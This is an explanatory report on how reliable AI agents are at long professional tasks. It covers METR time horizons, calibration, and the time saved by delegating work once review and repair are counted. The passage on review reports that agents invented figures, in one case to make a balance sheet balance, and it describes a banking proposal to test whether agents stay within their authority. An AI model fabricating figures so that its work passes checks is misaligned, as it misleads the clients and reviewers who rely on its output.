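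In METR's evaluation, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These figures give a *k* of about 0.8, so GPT-5 should complete about 87% of tasks a tenth as long as its 50% horizon and 13% of tasks ten times as long. These estimates would be useful to someone assigning many software tasks.

Horizons have since grown so long that METR has trouble measuring them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the suite contains few long tasks. In January, it had 31 tasks of more than eight hours, and METR had measured human times for only five of them (METR, 2026). Longer estimates also depend more on choices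 in the analysis. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

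The growth rate is better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A firm that wants to know whether today's agent can do a six-hour task needs the horizon, which is the less certain of the two measures.

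Task length, measured by how long humans take, is also a poor guide to difficulty for AI between 2 and 30 minutes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks to work out how difficulty for AI changes with the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rises in that range, so a 25-minute task is barely harder for an agent than a 3-minute one. Outside that range, it rises fairly steadily.

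Even near the horizon, where the average success rate is known, a task's length is not enough to predict whether an agent will fail it. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. By the previous section's split, roughly two-thirds of the variance comes from differences between the tasks and at most a third from luck, so most of these failures are predictable in principle, given other information about the task.

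This mixture also affects the 80% horizon. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of every task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review of research on AI and human expertise, put the ratio at roughly a quarter. GPT-5, which fails even some short tasks, had an 80% horizon less than a fifth of its 50% horizon, probably because tasks of the same length vary so much in how hard they are for it.

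### Does length matter outside software?

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found a much weaker effect of task length across the wider economy. They took tasks from a US Department of Labor database and kept those a language model could plausibly speed up by at least 10%. More than 40 models attempted examples of these tasks, and people with experience in the job rated the results from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the work without edits as at least minimally sufficient. The analysis used more than 17,000 ratings.

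On average, making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate from 60% to about 52%. The table compares this slope with METR's by showing how a model's success rate on a task it completes half the time would change if the task were ten times as long.

| Models and tasks | 50% success at | 80% success at | Success on a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 13% |
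| Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks, February 2026, before the correction | 14.5 hours | 63 minutes | 23% |
| Over 40 models on worker-rated tasks | about 55 hours | about 7 seconds | 42% |

The seven-second figure comes from extending a nearly flat curve far beyond the data, and nobody rated tasks that short, so it shouldn't be taken literally. An 80% horizon means little when task length hardly affects success, and shortening the tasks would not get these models to 80%.

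How steeply success falls as tasks get longer affects how agents improve as well as how they fail. If it falls steeply, a small gain in ability suddenly lets an agent complete a whole range of tasks it used to fail, whereas if it falls gradually, the same gain raises success a little on tasks of every length. Mertens and colleagues compared newer models with older ones and found a small rise at every length.

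Several differences between the studies could explain why their slopes differ so much. METR's tasks are meant to be hard to split into independent pieces, so an early mistake can ruin the rest. A program usually checks whether the result is correct, and it applies the same test to long and short tasks. The workers rated written answers, and someone who skims a long report may miss errors they would notice in a short one.

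The workers also estimated how long the tasks take. Errors in those estimates flatten the curve, because some tasks listed as long are really short and vice versa. But if the true slope were as steep as GPT-5's in METR's tests, the random errors would need about five times the variance of the real task lengths to explain the whole difference. Mixing occupations and models doesn't explain it either, because the slope was about the same or flatter when Mertens and colleagues controlled for both.

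In about a quarter of job families, success rates fell clearly as tasks got longer, by 6 to 23 percentage points for a task ten times as long. In the others, the effect of length was indistinguishable from zero. A firm therefore can't use a time horizon measured on software tasks to decide which legal or administrative tasks to give an agent.

Even in software, an agent's time horizon on a benchmark may not predict how long a task it can handle in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use agents internally. Naam estimated that the best model available on September 1, 2026 would have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. The internal data implied horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the benchmark figure was 133 and 177 times as long. When Naam used the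 same models for the benchmark and internal figures, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

These ratios are rough. Naam extrapolated the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI capability instead of measuring them. Real work may also include requests that nobody could complete, which would lower the success rate at any task length. But ordinary work tends to be messier than a benchmark, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test checks it.

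### Difficulty

An agent usually does worst on the hardest tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, the benchmark of long professional tasks from the previous section, systems tested in mid-2026 passed about a quarter of the tasks overall but under 3% of the hardest. Predicting failure on any one of those hardest tasks would nearly always have been right.

A label like this is much less helpful for the remaining tasks. Suppose the hardest tasks made up a fifth of the benchmark. The systems would then have passed only about 31% of the others, so even if a firm withheld the hardest fifth from them, they would still fail most of the tasks they were given.

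The label must also exist before the agent starts. Researchers can sort benchmark tasks by how often agents fail them, but a firm with a new task has to ask a person how hard it looks. Tasks that are hard for people can be easy for agents. Claude Opus 5, for example, did far better than licensed accountants on Mercor's simplified tasks. An accountant who delegated all but the hardest-looking tasks might have kept the ones Opus 5 could do perfectly.

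Some tasks are hard for every model. One task in ExpertCrowd-SWE, Vrdoljak and colleagues' benchmark of 100 software changes, was to make a compiler export a hardware description language, and each of the seven models averaged between 2.3% and 2.7% on it. Across tasks, the seven models' average score ranged from 2.5% to 69.5%. Difficulty is therefore partly shared among agents, but the surest way to measure it is to have several agents attempt the task.

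### Type of task

Agents' success rates vary widely by type of task, even within one line of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model), according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026). The figures come from *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's report on how its own researchers use agents. Overall, the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Anyone who knew only that average would underestimate the agents on training-run checks and overestimate them on complex inference coding.

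The type of task also matters more than its length in the study by Mertens and colleagues. The models' average success rate ranged from 47% on legal tasks to 73% on the written side of installation, maintenance and repair. At the average rate at which success fell with length in the study, a task would have to become about 4,000 times as long to lower the success rate by those 26 percentage points. Some of the difference could come from stricter raters in law. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time horizon to other fields, such as self-driving and using a computer, and found that horizons grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length.

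These categories are still broad, and Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *When AI Designs AI* how much results can vary within one. They asked six agents, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, to design methods for six machine learning problems, and compared the results with the best published human method for each. Each agent worked on every problem twice, once with a prepared set of human papers and code and once without, which made 72 configurations. An agent had up to 24 hours on one graphics processor and could submit ten solutions, and the best one counted.

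| Problem | Best human result | Best agent result | Configurations that matched the human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising emotions in text (higher is better) | 0.5518 | 0.5635 | 8 of 12 |
| Identifying birds in photographs (higher) | 0.9310 | 0.9355 | 1 of 12 |
| Forecasting weather data (lower) | 0.2170 | 0.2070 | 1 of 12 |
| Sorting research papers by subject (higher) | 0.7803 | 0.7709 | 0 of 12 |
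| Predicting links between proteins (higher) | 0.7655 | 0.6488 | 0 of 12 |
| Forecasting readings from electrical transformers (lower) | 0.3748 | 0.5047 | 0 of 12 |

Only 10 of the 72 configurations matched or beat the human result. Eight of these 10 were on the emotion problem, and the other two were spread across two of the remaining five problems. Agents' results varied even between similar tasks. In forecasting, one agent beat the best human method on the weather data, but the best agent's error on the transformer data was 35% higher than the human one. The paper-sorting and protein problems both involve networks, but the best agent was about 1% behind the human result on one and 15% behind on the other.

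Predicting failure every time would have been correct for 62 of the 72 configurations, or 86%. Predicting success on the emotion problem and failure on the others would have been correct for 66, or 92%. That improvement is modest, and making the second prediction required seeing the results first.

The standard was demanding, because each human result was the best of 24 to 81 collected methods, and a typical researcher would not match it either. A better predictor may be whether a problem needs a new technique. Yang and colleagues broke each method down into its main design choices and found that 96.8% of the agents' methods fell within the range of designs people had already used. Nearly half had exactly the same design as a published method. Agents might therefore do well where a new combination of known techniques is enough and badly where it is not. But it is hard to know whether a problem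 needs a new technique before solving it.

### Another model's result

One leading model's score on a task did not reliably predict the other's in the study by Vrdoljak and colleagues, in which every model attempted the same tasks. The two leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had average scores so close that the difference could be due to chance, but their scores on individual tasks had a correlation of only 0.42. They differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and Astra on six.

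If a predictor has a correlation of *r* with the score, using it multiplies the typical error of a prediction by √(1 − *r*²). Judging by the published margin of error, Opus 5.5's scores had a standard deviation of about 24 points across tasks, so someone who predicted its average every time would typically be wrong by about that much. Knowing Astra's score on the task would reduce that error to about 22 points, which is hardly worth the cost of running Astra.

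The two models are good at different tasks. The low correlation between their scores isn't due to luck, since each task score is an average of five runs, and removing the remaining run-to-run variation would raise the correlation only slightly.

A weaker model can beat a much stronger one on a particular task. One task concerned how cancelling a job in a task queue should affect the program running it. Opus 5.5 scored zero on every run, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%, although its average over the whole benchmark was less than half of Opus 5.5's. The grader gave zero to any change that broke a condition the project's maintainers would insist on, however good the rest of the change was. A model's overall score is a poor guide to whether it will make a particular mistake of this kind.

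The tasks may exaggerate how often one model succeeds where the other fails. Vrdoljak and colleagues selected them to be difficult for leading models, which removed many tasks that all of those models would have done well. On ordinary software work, both models probably succeed on most of the same easy tasks, so one model's result would be a better guide to the other's.

The same model's earlier results are a much better guide. Based on the published variation between runs, the correlation between two attempts at the same task could be as high as about 0.74 for Opus 5.5 and 0.94 for Astra. Clients seldom need exactly the same task twice, but many have monthly reports or reconciliations that are nearly the same each time. A firm would probably learn more from testing the model on a few old ones with known answers than from any published benchmark. It would have to repeat the test when the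 model changes, even if the new model has the same average score.

### The jagged frontier

The term for this unevenness, the *jagged frontier*, comes from a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Consultants who used GPT-4 worked faster and better on 18 tasks within its abilities. On another task, designed to be just beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than consultants who worked without it. The frontier is called jagged because tasks that seem equally difficult can lie on opposite sides of it.

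GPT-4 is long out of date, and the gaps that remain in newer models are harder to describe. Ethan Mollick, one of the experiment's co-authors, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release and called it "almost" a general intelligence for work at a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he argues that its gaps are now mostly in taste and judgment, and no longer in simple errors or made-up facts.

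In one test, Mollick had Fable recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable researched the course, wrote the material and built a website, which Mollick thinks would have taken people months. Mollick and other AI models checked the work and found no major errors. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game in which the reader had to ring bells. When Mollick asked for explanations of why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered, Fable wrote confident readings without considering what Auden had said about the poems.

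Fable fixed each fault within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but detected none of them itself. Mollick isn't sure whether the faults came from the model's judgment, a difference in taste, or an incomplete request. This is one person's experience with a few chosen challenges, so it can't show how common such faults are, but it suggests that a client would have found them hard to predict. A client might reasonably have expected Fable to get facts about an obscure course wrong, but it got those right.

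### Does the agent know when it is likely to be wrong?

Unevenness would be much less of a problem if agents reported low confidence in their bad work. In their study of reliability, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent after each task how confident it was in its result, then compared its stated confidence with whether it had succeeded.

An agent's confidence can be informative in two ways. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate, so a well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates successes from failures. Its score is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success. Perfect discrimination scores 1, and random confidence scores about 0.5.

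For deciding which work to trust, calibration matters less than discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but a client can't tell from its confidence which results to doubt. Another agent with the same success rate reports 95% confidence after every success and 90% after every failure. It is badly overconfident about its failures, but a client who learned the pattern could identify every one.

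Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, and Claude models did particularly well. Margondai and colleagues note that in earlier studies, models tended to state a confidence of 80% to 100% whether or not they were right. Discrimination generally improved on the airline customer service tasks but not on the general research questions, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Clients most need a warning on harder questions, but both measures were somewhat worse on those.

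Some apparent overconfidence comes from errors in the benchmark, because an agent that is sure of a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues measured noticeably better calibration when they left those tasks out.

Suppose an agent delivers 100 pieces of work, 30 of them bad, and someone checks the 30 about which it was least confident. If the agent's confidence is unrelated to quality, the checker catches about 9 of the bad ones. With moderately good discrimination of 0.8, the checker catches about 18, assuming that confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for good and bad work. That leaves about 12 bad pieces among the 70 unchecked, or about one in six.

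The researchers asked for confidence after the work was done, so a client could not have used even perfect confidence scores to decide which tasks to withhold. An agent could also give a forecast before it starts. When Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year, it put the chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick stopped the experiment before the outcome was known, and a single result would not have shown whether the forecast was accurate. Testing such forecasts would take many tasks, with the agent's estimate recorded before each one. Faults of taste would still be difficult to catch, because an agent that does not detect anything wrong with a joyless website has no basis for reporting low confidence in it.

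## When does handing a professional task to an agent save time?

Handing a task to an agent saves time if the hours saved on usable deliverables exceed the hours spent running the agent and checking all its output. On the FrontierFinance tasks, GPT-5.4 would probably have saved time for a firm that could repair each of the model's workbooks in a few hours, while Claude Opus 4.6 might not have. Studies of people who work with AI have found both time saved and time lost.

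### Counting review, repair and rebuilding

Suppose an expert gives a task to an agent and reviews the result. If the work is usable, the expert repairs it, and if not, the expert does the task from scratch. On average, this takes

expected hours = agent time + review time + usable share × repair time + unusable share × expert's own time

Most of the figures come from FrontierFinance. The experts took an average of 18.3 hours per task. Two of GPT-5.4's ten workbooks and six of Opus 4.6's needed rebuilding. Krumdick and colleagues report that grading took just over 2.5 hours per task, which can serve as an estimate of review time. They did not time any repairs, so the table shows how long repairs could take before using the agent no longer saves time.

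| Hours per task | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent time | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Review time | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Rebuilding (20% or 60% of 18.3 hours) | 3.7 | 11.0 |
| Total before any repair | 7.1 | 14.2 |
| Saving before any repair | 11.2 | 4.1 |
| Longest average repair that still saves time | 14.0 | 10.3 |

If repairs took five hours, GPT-5.4 would save about 7.2 hours per task, or 39%, and Opus 4.6 about 2.1 hours, or 12%. Both savings are much smaller than a 19-to-1 time gap suggests.

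The condition for saving time is easier to use in this form:

usable share × (expert's own time − repair time) > agent time + review time

If repairs take five hours, about a quarter of either agent's workbooks must be usable for delegation to save time. GPT-5.4 almost certainly meets this condition, because even the highest plausible estimate of its rebuild rate, 56%, leaves 44% usable. Opus 4.6's true rebuild rate could be as high as 88%, which would leave only 12% usable, so ten tasks are too few to determine whether it saves time.

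The length of the task matters a great deal. Lender models took the experts about 7 hours, and at a 20% rebuild rate, GPT-5.4 saves time on those only if repairs take less than about 3 hours. Three-statement models took 35 hours, and there the limit is about 31 hours. (This assumes 2.5 hours of review for both, although the larger workbooks probably need more.)

The calculation may understate the time agents save, because it counts the hours spent reviewing their work but not the experts' work. At a bank, someone senior would check an analyst's workbook too. If every finished workbook gets the same 2.5-hour review, handing the task to an agent saves time as long as repairs take less than 16.5 hours for GPT-5.4 or 12.8 for Opus 4.6. However, a senior reviewer's hour costs more than an analyst's, so a firm would save a smaller share of its wage bill than of its hours.

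The agent's running time doesn't need to count if the expert does other work in the meantime, but leaving it out makes little difference here because review takes much longer. Review also limits how much time better agents can save. Even if an agent's workbooks never needed repair, running the agent and reviewing its work would still take about 3.5 hours, which is 5 times as fast as an expert instead of 19 times.

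### Faults that the reviewer misses

So far, the calculation assumes that the reviewer finds every fault. If some get through, they add

extra chance that a serious fault gets through × hours that the fault costs

Only the extra chance counts, because experts' own work also contains faults that nobody notices.

Suppose GPT-5.4 saves 7.2 hours per task, but one more serious fault gets through per 200 tasks than with an expert, and each does damage equivalent to 2,000 hours of work. These faults add an average of 10 hours per task, which turns the saving into a loss of 2.8 hours. The firm might not find out for a long time, because there is a 61% chance that none of these extra faults occurs in the first 100 tasks, and every one of those tasks would have seemed to save time.

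In finance, a single fault can cost far more than that. Krumdick and colleagues note that an error of one percentage point in the discount rate can change a company's estimated value by hundreds of millions of dollars. If an expert's hour costs $100, saving 7.2 hours on a task is worth $720, and one extra $10 million fault in about 14,000 tasks would cancel the saving. No benchmark of professional work is large enough to rule out a rate that low. Ten tasks without a serious fault are compatible with a true fault rate of up to 26%.

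A longer review catches more errors but saves less time. The agents' workbooks sometimes contained invented figures among correct ones, which Krumdick and colleagues say are difficult to detect without detailed inspection, so 2.5 hours of review may not be enough. A quick look is enough for a rough draft that nobody will rely on, because a missed error does almost no harm.

### When is a second attempt worth reviewing?

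If the first deliverable is unusable, the expert can take over or ask the agent to try again. Trying again saves time on average if the chance of a usable result is greater than

(agent time + review time) / (expert's own time − repair time)

For GPT-5.4 with five-hour repairs, this threshold is 26%. GPT-5.4's workbooks were usable 80% of the time across all tasks, but its chance of success may be much lower on a task it has just failed. In ShellBench, the large test of everyday tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 62.5% of its attempts, but the variation between its runs implies that a second attempt at a task it had just failed would succeed only about 23% of the time. If GPT-5.4's chances fell as sharply, a second workbook would not be worth a full review.

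A quick check can make a second attempt by the agent worthwhile. If the expert could recognise an unusable workbook in 15 minutes and fully reviewed only the others, the second attempt would need only an 11% chance of success to save time. Telling the agent what was wrong with the first attempt should also improve its chances.

### GDPval's estimate

Patwardhan and colleagues made a similar calculation for GDPval. Experts reported an average of 404 minutes per task, and graders took an average of 109 minutes to assess a task for the first time. The calculation has no repair term, so the expert either uses the model's deliverable or does the whole task again:

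expected minutes = model's time + 109 + (1 − win rate) × 404

The table shows the time an expert takes working alone divided by the time taken when using the model. A figure below 1 means that using the model takes longer.

| Model | Win rate | No review | One attempt, then redo | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
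| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

Handing a task to a model saves the expert time only if the model's win rate, the share of its work that is good enough, is above about 28%. GPT-5 is 90 times as fast as an expert if nobody reviews its work. If the expert reviews one attempt by GPT-5 and redoes the task when the attempt isn't good enough, the task takes about 360 minutes, compared with 404 for the expert alone. The cost advantage shrinks even more: working alone, the expert costs 474 times as much as GPT-5 without review, but only 1.18 times as much as GPT-5 with review and redoing. GPT-4o was the fastest of the four models but would have slowed the expert down, because its work was so seldom good enough.

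These figures probably understate how much time GPT-5 could have saved in 2025. They include time for a complete redo whenever the human deliverable was better, yet about half of the ratings of GPT-5's losing deliverables were "acceptable but subpar". If experts had redone only the roughly 18% of GPT-5's deliverables that lost and were unusable, using GPT-5 would have been about 2.2 times as fast as working alone. The graders were also comparing at least two deliverables, so assessing one might take less than 109 minutes.

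Two other simplifications favour the model. The column for repeated attempts assumes that the model is as likely to win after a failure as before it, which is doubtful for the reason given above. Patwardhan and colleagues expect the chance to rise, because the expert would improve the prompt. They also leave out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which made up about 3% of GPT-5's losses, or nearly 2% of its deliverables. If reviewers missed one in ten of those mistakes, and each took about 400 hours to fix, the time lost would cancel out the 44 minutes saved per task.

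### Feedback from freelancers

Upwork, the freelance marketplace, tested what happens when an expert tells the agent what to fix. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave 322 real client jobs to agents based on Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. The jobs were simple, clearly described and fixed in price. Experienced freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and marked each one as passed or failed, with comments. A job counted as complete only if it passed every criterion labelled critical or important. If it failed, the agent could use the comments to try again.

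| Agent | Complete on first attempt | Complete after one round of feedback | Retries that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

VentureBeat reported that working with experts raised agents' completion rates by "up to 70%". That is the relative increase for GPT-5, whose completion rate rose by 14 percentage points. With expert help, GPT-5 still failed two-thirds of the jobs.

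Each round of review took about 20 minutes, according to VentureBeat. Counting the first check of every job and the second check of retries, experts spent about 30 minutes per job reviewing Claude Sonnet 4's work and about 35 minutes reviewing GPT-5's. A freelancer would then have to do the unfinished jobs. Ignoring the agents' own working time and assuming completed jobs need no repair, delegation saves time on jobs that would take a freelancer more than about an hour with Claude Sonnet 4, or 1.7 hours with GPT-5. On a five-hour job, it would save about 41% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4 and 22% with GPT-5.

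Andrew Rabinovich, Upwork's chief technology officer and an author of *UpBench*, told VentureBeat that the time needed with an agent is "orders of magnitude different" from the time a person needs alone. That could be true of a job the agent completes, but it can't be true on average after one round of feedback, because someone still has to do at least 49% of the jobs by hand. Upwork earns money from freelancers' work, so it has an interest in finding that agents need their help.

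The jobs were easier than most of Upwork's business. They cost under $500 and represent less than 6% of the money spent on the platform. The criteria left out taste and polish, so a client might not pay for a job that counted as complete. All three models are now old, and newer ones would presumably complete more jobs without help.

Yi and colleagues also calculate when each way of working is worth the money. They multiply the value of the task by the chance of success and subtract the cost of the work. They conclude that agents alone suit low-value tasks, agents with feedback suit medium-value tasks, and people alone suit the most valuable ones. But this leaves out trying an agent first and using a person if it fails. When a reviewer reliably notices failures, that approach is nearly as safe as using a person from the start, and on a long task it costs little extra. Keeping the most valuable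 work for people makes sense mainly when failures are hard to notice or there is no time to start again.

### Software developers with and without AI

The best-known experiment on whether AI saves experts time found that it slowed them down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 developers chose 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and could work without it if they expected it not to help.

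Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. People's impressions of how much time an agent saves them are therefore weak evidence.

Conditions in the trial were poor for saving time with AI. The tasks took only about two hours, and the developers already knew the code well, so there was little time to save. They accepted less than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it, in addition to the time they spent writing prompts. The slowdown was larger on tasks they were more familiar with. The trial did not test handing over whole tasks to an agent, and according to its report, people working on small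 new projects or in unfamiliar code could still gain a lot.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that METR began in August 2025 with newer tools. The follow-up covered 57 developers and over 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI than without it, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect in either group.

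METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true saving is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The experiment therefore left out many of the people and tasks for which AI would save the most time. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Some developers also worked on something else while the agent ran, so their hours were hard to count.

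Giving everyone the same task avoids the problem of people choosing which tasks to submit. In METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of human work to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. A better model can save people time on such a task, but this comparison doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

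Evidence from companies suggests that much of the gain in writing code is lost to extra review. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed work records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding agents raised developers' code output, but the firms' output of finished software did not rise to match. Reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, cites records that the analytics company Faros AI gathered on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than individual output.

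Self-reported gains are larger. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how much the developers in the 2025 trial had overestimated AI's benefit.

### How much does uneven quality matter?

Uneven quality matters little if checking is quick. Suppose an expert can tell in six minutes whether an agent has completed an 18.3-hour task. Even if the agent succeeds only one time in ten, each attempt saves an average of 1.8 hours of work for six minutes of checking, and the expert can discard the failures. Checking can be nearly this quick for software with thorough automatic tests. People's work also varies in quality, and firms manage this by reviewing it.

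Krumdick and colleagues are more worried, because a small gap in average score can hide faults that make a deliverable useless. Opus 4.6 scored only nine points below GPT-5.4, but its saving before repairs was 4.1 hours, compared with 11.2 for GPT-5.4. Simple checks also miss some faults. For example, a reviewer who checked only that the balance sheet balanced would approve a workbook in which the agent had invented figures to make it balance.

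Whether handing a job to an agent saves time depends on having a quick check that bad work can't pass. Automatic tests provide one only if they cover everything the client needs, and professional advice often can't be checked this way.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, includes a tax question from a client, Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. US homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. An agent correctly told Anna that she would meet this condition on either date, but didn't mention that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027. If the sale fell through and another took eight months, she could lose the tax break.

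Every statement in that advice could be correct, so a reviewer who checks each one would find nothing wrong. To notice the missing deadline, the reviewer has to know the rule and think about what could happen to the sale, which is most of the work of giving the advice. In such cases, reviewing the agent's work takes an expert almost as long as doing the task, so delegation saves little time. A junior employee's review could cost less but would be more likely to miss the deadline.

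Repeating the task with OpenAI's Astra wouldn't have helped either, because it overlooked the deadline in all five attempts. Anthropic's Opus caught it in all five, so comparing the two models' answers would have exposed the omission. But Opus isn't a dependable reviewer. In another task, Opus 5.5 told a separating couple that they weren't legally married, which it had assumed without checking.

A reviewer can spot some omissions only by checking the client's files. One client in the benchmark assumes that his company operates only in Alabama, but a log of its jobs shows crews working in five states, which affects where it owes tax. The tasks come with a median of 30 files, and a reviewer who reads only the deliverable would not see the log. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, met at least 95% of the criteria in only 10.8% of its attempts. The threshold is strict, and an attempt that falls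 short may still be useful to a tax adviser who knows what to add.

### Deciding what to hand over

A firm can find out whether an agent saves time by testing it on old tasks and recording the hours spent on review and repair, and how often starting again would have been quicker. If 4 of 20 deliverables needed rebuilding, the true rebuild rate would probably be between 6% and 44%. Even a range that wide is often enough to make a decision, since GPT-5.4 in the example above saves time at any rebuild rate below 74%. Running each task several times would show which kinds of task the firm should keep for its staff.

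Cheap mistakes can go into an average, but rare and expensive ones need a minimum standard of their own. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a system for banks based on this idea. A *profile* describes one agent as one institution uses it:

- how much it does without approval
- the setting in which it works
- the actions it may and may not take
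- the controls that contain it.

The institution sets minimum results, called floors, before testing. If the agent fails a safety floor, the institution can't issue the profile, however good the average is. A payment agent might complete every ordinary transfer and still fail because it didn't stop to ask about one that exceeded its authority. The tests include repeated runs in the institution's own environment. A profile normally lapses if the model or harness changes in a way that could affect the results.

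Hsu and colleagues also want evidence that human reviewers actually check what they approve. If reviewers approve everything within seconds, the institution would have to classify the agent as one that works without step-by-step approval, whatever its official rules say. To test reviewers, they propose mixing harmless but incorrect actions in with the agent's real ones, counting how many the reviewers catch, and blocking any they miss before they take effect. A firm could plant faults in deliverables in the same way. If a reviewer finds 16 of 20 planted faults, the miss rate is about 20%, a figure that the calculations above all leave out. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, though, and the test doesn't cover kinds of faults that no one thought to plant.

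The proposal is a working draft that mostly concerns whether an agent stays within its limits. An agent with a satisfactory profile could still produce workbooks that take longer to repair than to build from scratch, so a firm would need to measure separately whether the agent saves time.

People usually decide whether to hand over one task at a time rather than a whole job. Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI call a score of 65% on their own work "still a failed task", because someone has to find and fix each mistake. But they have partly handed over basic charts, which Claude Fable 5.1 usually gets right. That is reliable enough for basic charts, because an editor can spot a bad one at a glance and ask for another, but it would not be enough for a pilot experiment like GPT-6 Astra's, where finding the mistake meant examining the failed runs.
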